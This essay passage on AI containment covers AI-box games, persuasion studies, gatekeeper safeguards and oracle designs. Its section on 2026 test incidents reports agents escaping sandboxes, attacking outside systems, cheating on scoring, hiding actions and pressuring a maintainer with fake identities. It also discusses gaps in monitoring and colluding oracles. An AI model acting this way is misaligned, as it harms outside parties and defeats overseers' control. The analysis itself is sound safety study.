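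The rules also make the game unlike real gatekeeping. A player can win by typing "no" for two hours, but a real gatekeeper who refused everything would get no output from the AI. On the other hand, a real gatekeeper could test an answer, ask a colleague or take longer to decide, and the rules forbid all of these or let the AI player decide how they turn out. In *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating*, the gatekeeper won by acting like a bureaucracy, citing regulations and checking with imaginary colleagues until the time ran out. By then the AI player had obtained hospital databases, live video from people's phones and the release of nanobots into the atmosphere, none of which counted as getting out under Yudkowsky's rules.

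### What experiments have measured

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) have since measured how persuasive AI systems are. Their paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, paid volunteers rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

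The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. These debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and earned more if they did well. They moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to the control group, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

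The fourth experiment measured behavior. Volunteers talked to an AI or to one of 18 professional canvassers, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. Relative to the control group, the average gift rose by 6.6 pence with the canvassers and 21.3 pence with the AI.

In all four experiments, people had agreed to a conversation about the subject. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion on people who had not. For four weeks, 3,160 people used a chatbot built for the study. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation. This moved support for a payment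 of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved support by 21 points.

This is partly because 40 percent of the first group never encountered the subject. But Velez and colleagues estimate that even among people who did hear the covert arguments, the effect was only about a fifth as large as in the open conversation. The covert arguments were usually brief remarks in a discussion of something else. People who heard them also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were a little less willing to keep using it.

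### From paid volunteers to a trained gatekeeper

A gatekeeper should be harder to persuade than these volunteers, who had no duty to resist and little to lose by changing their minds. The policy questions also had reasonable arguments on both sides. Shifting someone's opinion a dozen points on a scale is much easier than getting them to break a rule they have promised to keep.

Suspicion helps a reader resist persuasion, though perhaps less than one would hope. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, gave some of their 3,208 participants a short warning that language models can have instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in people's views by 48 percent, so those who received it still moved about half as far as the others. In one of the two studies, some participants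 also learned which way the AI would argue, but this gave no detectable extra protection. A trained professional might do much better than people who had read only a few sentences of warning.

Knowledge of the subject offers some protection too. In the policy experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. More worryingly for a gatekeeper, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and how much readers thought the persuader had made things up. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that models allowed to lie could substantially raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it. Participants rated the AI that promoted a conspiracy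 theory as more informative than the one that argued against it. But later corrections reversed the increase in belief, which is a reason to have someone else check the facts before anyone acts on an answer.

Experience may also make a gatekeeper harder to persuade. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports that people complied less over repeated interactions once they had seen that the AI was unreliable. This would help against a system that often misled its reader, but a misaligned system might give excellent answers for months, and the gatekeeper would learn to trust it.

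The low figure for covert persuasion is only partly reassuring. A gatekeeper reads the system's output every day and must decide how to act on each answer, so the system has far more chances to persuade than a chatbot that can do so only when a user mentions the economy. The system may also have much more knowledge of the subject than the gatekeeper. And the gatekeeper cannot ignore good arguments, because the job is to approve answers that deserve it.

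A trained reader with time to think is probably a useful barrier against systems like today's, although none of these experiments tested such a reader. The experiments also measured only ordinary argument. Hackenburg and colleagues trace most of the AI's advantage to the number of factual claims it could fit into a conversation. Point 36 is about methods that people would not recognize, so such results can't confirm or refute it.

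### Safeguards for the reader

Most safeguards for the person reading the output are meant to prevent persuasion. They do less to address the more general problem, raised on the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, that people may carry out a plan they do not understand even if no one has manipulated them.

One safeguard is to have several readers and act on an answer only if all of them approve it. Suppose each reader wrongly approves one harmful answer in ten and wrongly rejects one good answer in ten. If their mistakes are independent, requiring three approvals lets through only one harmful answer in a thousand, but it blocks 27 percent of the good ones. Requiring seven blocks more than half of the good ones. The same text may well mislead all the readers in the same way, which would make the safeguard less effective. In 2002 Yudkowsky suggested versions of the game with a committee of gatekeepers,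 but said he did not have time to run them.

Operators can also ensure that nobody who talks to the system has the power to release it. A commenter on *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating* proposed this, along with a small, well-vetted staff and short sessions. The people who can release the system then have to rely on reports from those who talk to it, which protects them from the system's own words but not from a colleague it has convinced.

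Another safeguard is a compulsory delay. After a good deal of reflection, SoundLogic said that letting Tuxedage out had not been the right decision. SoundLogic added that the willingness to do it had lasted quite a while, so a pause of a few minutes might not have helped. The effects that Hackenburg and colleagues measured fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, but over 5 to 10 months. Few operators would wait that long for an answer, and an overnight delay might achieve much less.

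The evidence on short answers is better. In one experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to about 55 words every 92 seconds, roughly the length and speed of the debaters' messages. It had been writing 294 words almost instantly. Under the limit, it did no better than debaters who had trained for about eight hours with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. Its effect on opinion fell by 4.2 points, or about 30 percent, but it was still as persuasive as some of the best human debaters available. The limit also cut checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Removing claims makes an answer less persuasive, but a gatekeeper may need those claims to judge whether the answer is right.

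A different approach is to give the reader an adviser. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) had 120 people each make four decisions while talking to an AI. In two of the four, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting access to the user's entire home folder when it was supposed to be helping build a website. People did what the AI wanted 65.4 percent of the time, but only 30.4 percent of the time when a second, weaker AI read the conversation and privately warned them of possible manipulation. In honest conversations, the warnings lowered the share of good decisions by 8.6 percentage points, partly because the adviser sometimes mistook a fair discussion of trade-offs for manipulation. A much more capable system might also learn to mislead the adviser, which reads the same messages as the person it is protecting.

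Fixed formats, such as the multiple-choice answers that Babcock and colleagues class as heavy containment, restrict the output most. But the operators must already have thought of the right answer and listed it, which rules out most of the inventions and explanations they might want from a system more capable than themselves. The system can also choose a wrong answer, and the reader then has no reasoning to examine.

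## What the 2026 escapes from test environments show

Several times in 2026, AI systems under test reached the internet and acted against real computers and people. Support for the four premises of the scaling argument had come mostly from thought experiments and ordinary software. These incidents make it possible to check the premises against actual AI systems.

In April, Anthropic reported that an early version of its model Claude Mythos Preview had escaped a secured test computer and reached the internet after a simulated user told it to try. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test left the environment meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Later that month, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that three Claude models had reached the internet during tests and gained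 access to three outside organizations' systems. In August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) described in its *Incident Report* how agents it was testing had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth Claude case, from January.

None of these environments was a strict box. The systems had tools for running code, and in every case except April's they were assigned to break into a computer. The testers had also left out some of the safeguards used on public models, to measure everything the systems could do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that such tests favor persistence and creative ways around obstacles, so they are unusually likely to produce this behavior.

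The disclosed cases are also a selected sample. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had published its own incident. Other developers may not have searched, or may have found incidents and not disclosed them. But successful containment is rarely reported either, so these cases don't show how often escapes happen overall.

### Stronger and weaker models

AISI's test comes closest to a fair comparison between models. AISI ran seven models on two simulated networks, a total of 122 times. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of the remaining 44. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large, but the runs were not fully independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that an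 earlier agent had left behind. The gap may also reflect differences in willingness as much as differences in ability.

Anthropic's cases suggest the opposite. Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models in the July disclosure, recognized in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real system and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. The newest, an unreleased research model, stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic is cautious about reading a trend into three incidents. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of training or because they can tell they are being tested. If they behave better because they can tell, their good behavior is weak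 evidence of what they would do elsewhere.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research examined the Hugging Face attack. They trace about 95 percent of the agents involved to one unreleased research model and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the two models as comparable in scale, so size alone does not explain the difference. OpenAI reports that agents probed the limits of their surroundings increasingly often during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that most of the trouble came from agents using an extremely large amount of reasoning.

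AI models had also just become much better at finding software flaws, the skill that an escape requires. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in April, as the first language model that could automatically find large numbers of severe flaws.

Ability seems to have mattered most where the way out was closed. Where it was open, older models went through it too.

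### Open doors and closed ones

In the cases Anthropic disclosed in July, the test machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the company and its testing partner, so its models did not have to defeat a barrier. The models had been told that the machines were offline. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, and none of them tried to break out of the *sandbox*, the isolated environment that separated them from AISI's other systems.

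OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox, which was meant to be sealed, but agents still got out through flaws that nobody knew about. In early July, after the agents' activity had caused an outage, security staff blocked a known weakness and rebuilt the affected service. The rebuild took place on July 8, according to OpenAI's timeline, and the agents were back on the internet the same day. The escapes are good evidence that real sandboxes have unknown flaws and that a capable system can find several of them. They are weaker evidence about the minimal environment that defenders of simple boxes have in mind, because this one contained shared software for the agents to use.

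The incidents also expose a weakness in the toy model, which treats every session as a fresh attempt. At both OpenAI and AISI, agents left messages that other agents found and used. Babcock and colleagues had warned in 2016 about data that survives from one test to the next. At OpenAI, roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the group. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long time. Operators who designed containment based on tests of one agent would have underestimated what the group could do.

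### Passing the test

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test was scored, according to Wijk and colleagues. An estimated 30 to 40 percent of the tasks were impossible by the permitted method. Many agents had already obtained the answer by cheating, but they believed the scoring program would check how they got it, so they looked for details of the program. OpenAI says a primary driver was looking up solutions online, but in both accounts the agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI's version of the scoring program did not check how they got their answers, so the attack did not improve their scores.

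Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) similarly concludes that the models in both companies' incidents stayed focused on their assigned tests and did not pursue independent goals. This resembles the case of the Mario-playing system and supports the fourth premise, that the system has some reason to try. It is much weaker evidence that AI systems want power or freedom for their own sake. However, OpenAI reports that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group, which looks like small-scale instrumental convergence.

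Of 533 agents active on their shared message board during the main period of the attack, more than 90 percent quickly joined in, even though agents recognized that it was unethical and outside their assignment. Others refused. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent told it to go ahead, which it treated as authorization.

Developers can influence these motives. Anthropic deliberately trained a model in 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack outside systems, while several of the company's public models misbehaved less. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure, and found that this tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software that surround the public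 ChatGPT. A better-trained system may therefore not try to break out of a flawed sandbox, although the training does not make the sandbox itself more secure.

### How long people took to notice

| Incident | Earliest known activity | When the testers understood it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | August |
| Anthropic, first three cases | April | July 24 |
| OpenAI | May 12 | July 19–20 |
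| AISI | July 25 | July 28 |

AISI responded fastest, stopping every run within an hour of a security alert. The alert came from general monitoring, because nobody was watching the test itself. At OpenAI, an internal team had seen disallowed internet access in late May, but the people who handled the July outage did not understand its significance. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but they did not cover these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

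Anthropic mostly reviewed samples of its test records after the fact, and samples can easily miss rare events. The first three incidents involved 6 runs out of 141,006, so a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4 percent chance of including any of the six. Anthropic's first search also missed the January case. It later scanned about 481 million records, far more than people could read, and found no other case as severe.

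The records may be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts examined. All the examples they saw were small experiments aimed at fooling the scoring program rather than people, but more careful disguises would have been harder to spot. The investigators also had so much material that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models under investigation, so its analysis was what Carlsmith calls untrusted labor.

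In AISI's most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, which makes this a real example of a gatekeeper resisting an AI. But AISI warns that in several cases the margin of safety was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

### Configuration errors or an early warning

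It is reasonable to see most of this as bad engineering. Anthropic considers its July cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and it later admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defense. The remedies are ordinary. Testers can cut off the internet by default and check that it is off, tell the system plainly what it may not touch, make sure every task is solvable, and watch the runs as they happen. Anthropic also searched recent tests run inside its own sandbox software and found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach something outside. If these measures work, the 2026 escapes show that developers had not yet taken available precautions.

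Many of the errors behind the escapes were old, and they had done little visible harm while the models were weaker. AISI had routinely allowed internet access in its cyber tests. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced. The same setting became dangerous when a more capable system ran in it, as one would expect if the scaling argument is right. Developers will keep making ordinary mistakes, especially while they have commercial reasons to give their systems more access. The OpenAI case is also hard to describe as a simple mistake, because agents escaped a validated environment and then escaped again after it was repaired.

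Both accounts fit the incidents of 2026, though Anthropic's cases favor the first and OpenAI's favors the second. If configuration was the whole problem, the repaired environments should keep containing models as the models improve. If the scaling argument is right, the environments should work for a while and then fail through subtler flaws. A year without escapes would not show which account is right if the models stayed at about the same ability.

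### Why the risk was still low

A system can break into a company without causing a catastrophe, and escape is only one of the six conditions on Barrett and Baum's fault tree. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the danger of catastrophic harm from misaligned models "low", up from "very low" in February. SiliconANGLE reports that the company attributed the change to the recent incidents.

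In October, METR published an outside assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and drew only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither.

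If they are right, the models of mid-2026 were safe largely because, like the weakest system in the toy model, they were not yet good enough at escaping or at doing serious damage afterwards. That protection shrinks with each improvement, and Anthropic lists as a limitation of its assessment that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. By August, Anthropic's staff were already making heavy use of an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5.

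## Why useful output carries influence out of the box

If builders fixed every flaw in the barriers, including those behind the 2026 escapes, the AI could affect the world only through the answers on the gatekeeper's screen. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that this influence would still be a problem.

On the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares present this as a dilemma. A computer buried in a dozen meters of concrete, with nobody allowed near it, is safe only because it has no effects, and it is as useless as Bostrom's machine with every channel cut. If developers let answers out and people act on them, the AI partly causes whatever follows, so the developers lose that safety.

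Useful output carries influence almost by definition, since an answer is useful only if it changes what somebody does, but that change need not be harmful. *Superintelligence 15*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's chapter about oracles, gives the pocket calculator as an example of a narrow superintelligent oracle. A calculator influences a shopkeeper who uses it to add up a bill, and nobody worries about this because the calculator doesn't choose its answers for what people will do with them. Any system can cause harm by mistake. To cause harm deliberately through its answers, a system must choose them at least partly for their consequences, and it must have enough possible answers for the choice to matter. Designers of safer oracles try to remove one of these two conditions.

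### Alice's hands

In Yudkowsky and Soares's main example, the AI is allowed to talk to only one person, Alice, and everyone hopes it will help her build technology that no human could have invented. To build it, Alice will almost certainly have to do many things she doesn't fully understand. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that by then the AI can act in the physical world through her.

A contained AI's output can carry influence even if the AI can't manipulate its user, though Yudkowsky and Soares think a smart enough AI probably could. Suppose it gives her a 300-step recipe for a new battery material. She can confirm that every step is legal, that she has the equipment and that no single step will poison her. But she could follow the recipe with her judgment intact and still not know what she is making, because it is much harder to confirm what all 300 steps make together. If she could work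 that out herself, she might not have needed the AI.

People often follow instructions they don't understand. A patient who takes a pill without knowing how it works relies on a doctor, a regulator and trials on earlier patients. Some of those people could judge the drug, and they weren't trying to poison anyone. Alice may have nobody like that to ask. Refusing every step whose purpose she can't explain would be a real safeguard, but it would limit her to inventions she can follow from beginning to end. She may lose fairly little this way with a mildly superhuman system, but with a superintelligence it might rule out most of what people wanted from it.

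### Does an oracle need goals?

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Dreams of Friendliness* argues that an oracle, a machine that only answers questions, needs goals to decide how to think, contrary to the suggestion that it would need none. It has to choose which information to gather, which methods to try and which of countless possible replies to give. This is easy to miss because answering a question can feel effortless. Someone who glances at a watch and says "7:30" doesn't notice wanting anything, but they had to buy the watch, and as a baby they had to learn to turn their head.

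The argument shows that something has to steer an oracle's thinking toward good answers, but not that the steering extends to what people do afterwards. A chess program, for example, searches hard for good moves without trying to influence the spectators. Yudkowsky objects that "do nothing except answer questions" is a hard goal to specify, but he says he isn't claiming that an oracle is impossible to build.

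One proposal is to give the AI an infinite penalty for any effect on the world other than through its answers. But a running computer moves electrons, and the gravity of a spinning hard drive shifts objects outside the room by about the width of a neutron. Small disturbances like these can grow into large ones. Everything the AI could do would therefore incur the infinite penalty, so the rule gives it no basis for choosing between actions. A finite penalty on large effects would avoid this problem, but designers would then have to specify which effects count, and the most useful answers tend to have large effects.

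The essay also raises a worry about the oracle's users. Politicians can order the use of nuclear weapons they could not have invented, and Yudkowsky has little confidence in people who use powers that no human could have invented. The oracle may not consider what will happen when its owner acts on an answer, or warn anyone about it. One reader imagined somebody asking how to take over the world and getting an answer that worked, which even an entirely honest oracle could give.

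### Points 28 to 30 of *AGI Ruin*

Yudkowsky gives the argument a more general form in points 28 to 30 of *AGI Ruin*, which the research institute MIRI hosts on its website. These points apply to any powerful AI, in a box or not. As premises and a conclusion, they run roughly as follows:

1. The AI is smarter than people in the domain where they want its help. It considers options that they don't, and they cannot foresee all the consequences of its output.
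2. The output takes effect in the real world, which people only partly understand, so they can't tell by inspecting it whether the results will be good.
3. A *pivotal act* is an action large enough to end the danger from other, uncontrolled AI systems. If people can't already carry one out, they lack some knowledge that an AI would need in order to plan it.
4. Therefore no output is both pivotal and something that people can check before they act on it.

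The first two premises are matters of degree. People build bridges without foreseeing every consequence because they know enough to rule out the worst outcomes. Yudkowsky's standard is stricter because he is considering plans from an adversary. He notes that people couldn't guarantee the effects of a plan from an equally intelligent, unaligned *human* who was trying to fool them.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow from the third premise, because people can often recognize an answer they couldn't have found. Someone who can't work out a lock's combination can test a suggested one in seconds, but the test shows only whether the lock opens. A plan for changing the world has many effects, and people need to know about at least all the terrible ones. The argument is therefore strong for sprawling plans but weaker for outputs where only one property matters.

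### Can modest gains add up?

Even if the conclusion is right, it covers only pivotal outputs, so someone who wants a better battery could accept it without worrying. Yudkowsky insists on pivotal acts because he expects a race. He writes that a sponge is perfectly safe, but that building one doesn't stop a less careful company from destroying the world six months later.

"Safe but useless" therefore has two meanings. The machine under the concrete is useless because nobody gets anything from it. An AI that safely designs batteries is useless only because it doesn't stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. Yudkowsky's usual example of an act that would stop them is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He doesn't recommend this, and says it slightly overstates the power required. He thinks there is no "weak pivotal act", meaning one that an AI weak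 enough to be safe could carry out, because others who want to build powerful AI will resist and are about as capable as whoever is trying to stop them.

The alternative is to collect many modest gains. Suppose people check each answer, act on it, and become 1 percent faster at finding flaws in their own software. A hundred such improvements would make them 2.7 times as fast, and 500 would make them about 145 times as fast. No single answer is pivotal, and people can usually notice and repair a mistake before it does much damage, whereas they would have to get one enormous act right the first time.

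The arithmetic overstates the benefit of this plan, because the easiest improvements usually come first and later ones add less. Each answer may also contain a harmful fault that the checkers missed, and the risk adds up over hundreds of answers, as it does with repeated questions to an oracle. Most such faults would do limited damage, unless a misaligned system had designed several to work together. And if everyone gets better at finding flaws, attackers benefit as well as defenders. People would have to choose improvements that favor defense and would need time to accumulate them.

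The main disagreement is probably about time. Yudkowsky expects that within two years of the first developer becoming able to destroy the world, five others will be too. He says restraint among the powerful developers would only delay this, unless hardware and software progress stopped everywhere. But the gradual plan needs such a delay, so someone who thinks governments or companies could win ten extra years has much less reason to insist on a pivotal act.

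### How much a short answer can carry

If people can't check everything a system might output, they can limit how much information it outputs. A *bit* is a choice between two possibilities, so an answer of *k* bits is one of 2ᵏ messages.

| Output | Bits | Possible messages |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | 2 |
| One of 32 listed options | 5 | 32 |
| One of 1,024 listed options | 10 | 1,024 |
| A thousand yes/no answers | 1,000 | about 10³⁰¹ |
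| Forty pages of text | about 960,000 | about 10²⁸⁹⁰⁰⁰ |

The last row assumes 3,000 characters a page and eight bits a character. The resulting size is roughly that of the control program in the water-treatment example.

Suppose a town can build its flood barrier at either of two sites, and its engineers have already approved plans for both. If a misaligned oracle can answer only "first" or "second", the most harm it can do is lead the town to build the worse barrier, because it can only choose between plans the engineers prepared.

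A thousand such answers carry 1,000 bits, enough for 125 characters of text, or about one long sentence. The risk depends on the questions. If each answer makes an unrelated choice between approved options, every option chosen is an approved one, although nobody will have examined how they all interact. If the operators instead ask for a program one binary digit at a time, the result is no safer than if the AI had delivered the program all at once.

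The number of bits in a reply limits how precisely the system can steer events, but one bit can still do enormous harm if the question is whether to launch a missile. Operators also have to count every feature of a reply that the system controls. If the system may refuse to answer, a yes/no question has three outcomes. If it can choose which second of a minute to reply in, it can send 60 times as many different messages, which adds almost six bits. Operators can prevent it from using timing this way by releasing every reply at a fixed time.

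### An oracle with a short list of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke base their *low-bandwidth oracle* on this kind of limit. They deliberately assume the worst about the system: it is arbitrarily intelligent, some message would get it released, and release would earn it more reward than anything else. The design works like this:

1. The operators draw up a list of allowed answers, none of which could lead to the oracle's release. They can also estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow anything shorter.
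2. The oracle picks an answer, and the operators act on it.
3. The operators watch what happens, reward the oracle for that one answer, and end the episode.

For example, the operators might give the oracle a list of companies and ask whose shares will do best over the next week. The reward is (n − r)/(n − 1), where n is the number of companies and r is the rank of the one the oracle picked. With five companies, the best pick earns 1, the second best 0.75 and the worst 0. Some questions, such as which research project is most promising, have no such obvious measure. In that case, the operators could fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did.

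If the reward covered several answers, the oracle could spread a dangerous message across them. Separate oracles can cause the same problem. Suppose the operators trust any message of up to 5 bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They could ask two oracles for 5 bits each. This is safe if they can verify the first half and reward the first oracle before they run the second. If they can only judge the halves together, each oracle could supply half of a message that releases them both.

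People also read these answers and may act on them, so a prediction can make itself true. For example, a forecast that a share price will rise may attract buyers who push it up. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer is still the best after people hear it. They warn most strongly against questions where the oracle can cause an unlikely outcome to become likely just by naming it.

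Like other fixed formats, this design rules out most inventions and explanations. It also assumes that the operators can tell which messages are dangerous. That seems reasonable for "yes" and "no", but nobody knows how long a message has to be before a superintelligence could use it to cause harm.

### An oracle that earns nothing from its readers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the *counterfactual oracle*, places no limit on the length of an answer. It removes the reward for steering the reader instead. Operators could do this by shutting the oracle down before anyone reads its answer, but then it would have no reason to give a good one. They therefore leave it to chance whether anybody reads it:

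1. The operators ask about something that a machine can measure later, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle answers. With some small probability, a random process hides the answer, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an *erasure*.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits three months, compares it with the real price and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

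In symbols, the reward is

R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the true value and o is the oracle's answer. S is a *proper scoring rule*, a formula that gives the best expected score to an honest estimate. One example is −(F − o)². The oracle earns nothing in any case where a person reads its answer, so a manipulative answer gains it nothing. It does best by estimating what F will be if nobody reads the answer. Because it answers before it knows whether there will be an erasure, people normally get to read that same honest estimate.

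Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, a company's profit was a fixed number. If the prediction was public, the profit was 70 percent of that number plus 60 percent of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if the public prediction was 6. The network's error fell to zero when nobody saw the prediction, but not when it was public. By their formula, even a perfectly trained network would underestimate profits in the public cases, because it predicts what a company would make if nobody saw the prediction, and publishing that prediction raises the profit by 30 percent.

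The oracle also learns only when its answer is erased. If one answer in 100 is erased, it takes about 100,000 questions to produce 1,000 training examples. After an erasure, the operators must not put the same question to a second oracle, because the first could anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. Asking whether a medical treatment works is informative only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure. The design therefore suits forecasts much better than inventions, since an automatic system would have to build and judge an invention without anyone reading the plans.

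Both designs assume that the system pursues the reward its designers wrote down. In point 16 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that training on an exact objective doesn't produce a system that keeps pursuing it in new situations. His example is evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans use contraception. If he is right, a counterfactual oracle might acquire some other goal and write answers meant to influence its readers. The low-bandwidth design is safer in that case, because the worst an oracle with unknown goals can do is pick the most harmful item on the list.

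### Comparing several oracles

Bostrom suggests building several oracles with slightly different code and information, and showing people an answer only if all of them agree. He expects this to reduce the risk of manipulation a little. The idea is that a question may have one true answer but many false ones, so oracles that lie independently will usually contradict one another.

*Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (2025) tells the story of students who miss an exam and blame a flat tire. The professor separates them and asks each one which tire it was. Two students who guess at random will agree one time in four, and three will agree one time in 16. The paper proposes applying the same test to many isolated superintelligences that check one another's work. The group whose judgments consistently agree decides what is correct, without human judgment.

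But misaligned systems have no reason to guess at random. Two students might both name the front right tire because it seems the obvious choice, and two AIs with similar training might independently choose the same misleading answer. They might even cooperate without exchanging messages. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* argues that designers can easily avoid such collusion among oracles, while Yudkowsky expects it from sufficiently advanced systems.

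Comparing oracles' answers also works only for questions with a single right answer. Two honest oracles could name the same year or chemical element, but they would be very unlikely to write the same forty-page control program. Operators would either reject nearly every long answer or need another way to judge whether two different programs are equally good.

### A sealed room and a short horizon

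A different way to remove the motive is to make sure that every reward is final before the AI's words can affect anything outside. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe a system called BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence:

1. An operator enters a room with the computer, and the door locks. No information can leave while the door is closed.
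2. The AI prints text on a screen. The operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1.
3. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step earns zero.
4. The AI chooses its text only to maximize reward in the current episode.

By the time the operator can act outside the box, the AI can no longer gain reward from what happens there. Even if it knew how to take over the world, doing so would not increase its reward. Cohen and colleagues present this as an exception to instrumental convergence.

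The AI still has to learn that its rewards work this way. The reward is stored as a number in the computer's memory, and the AI might instead come to believe that the stored number is what counts. It could then try to trick the operator into starting a process outside the box that later changes the number. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, nothing in the AI's past experience would show that this belief is wrong.

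To deal with this, Cohen and colleagues penalize memory use. The AI weighs many possible models of the world, and each model's starting weight is proportional to βˡ, where l is the amount of memory the model can use during an episode and β is a number between 0 and 1. A model in which outside events affect the current reward has to keep track of the outside world, so it should need more memory. With β = 0.5, 20 extra units of memory reduce a model's starting weight by a factor of about a million. Cohen and colleagues prove that as β approaches zero, the probability that the AI eventually and permanently stops using such models approaches 1. They also prove that the AI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who takes over its actions in some episodes so that it can learn.

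The safety proof assumes that sufficiently accurate models of the dangerous kind need more memory than the true one. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) offers some preliminary evidence for this from AI agents that did well on standard test tasks. Agents for larger tasks generally used more memory, but the increase was irregular. For two tasks of the same size by the paper's measure, the agents that used the least memory had neural networks with layers 400 units wide for one task and 1,600 for the other.

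BoMAI is also impossible to run in practice, because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. Cohen and colleagues hope the design will carry over to systems people can build. Their guarantee is that the AI will eventually be unambitious, and they have only informal arguments about its behavior before then.

The design also rewards the AI for convincing the operator. Correctness affects the reward only as far as the operator can recognize it, and the AI gets less reward if it advises the operator to leave the room early. Cohen and colleagues don't consider deception dangerous here, since an AI with no outside ambitions leaves people free to try again. If a convincing solution failed, a better-informed team could go back in, hear a new proposal, and in the next episode ask for the best argument against it. The researchers also describe a version that rewards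 the AI for improving the operator's predictions of real events. Blackmail worries them more, but they argue that an operator who receives a threat can make it empty by doing nothing in the outside world.

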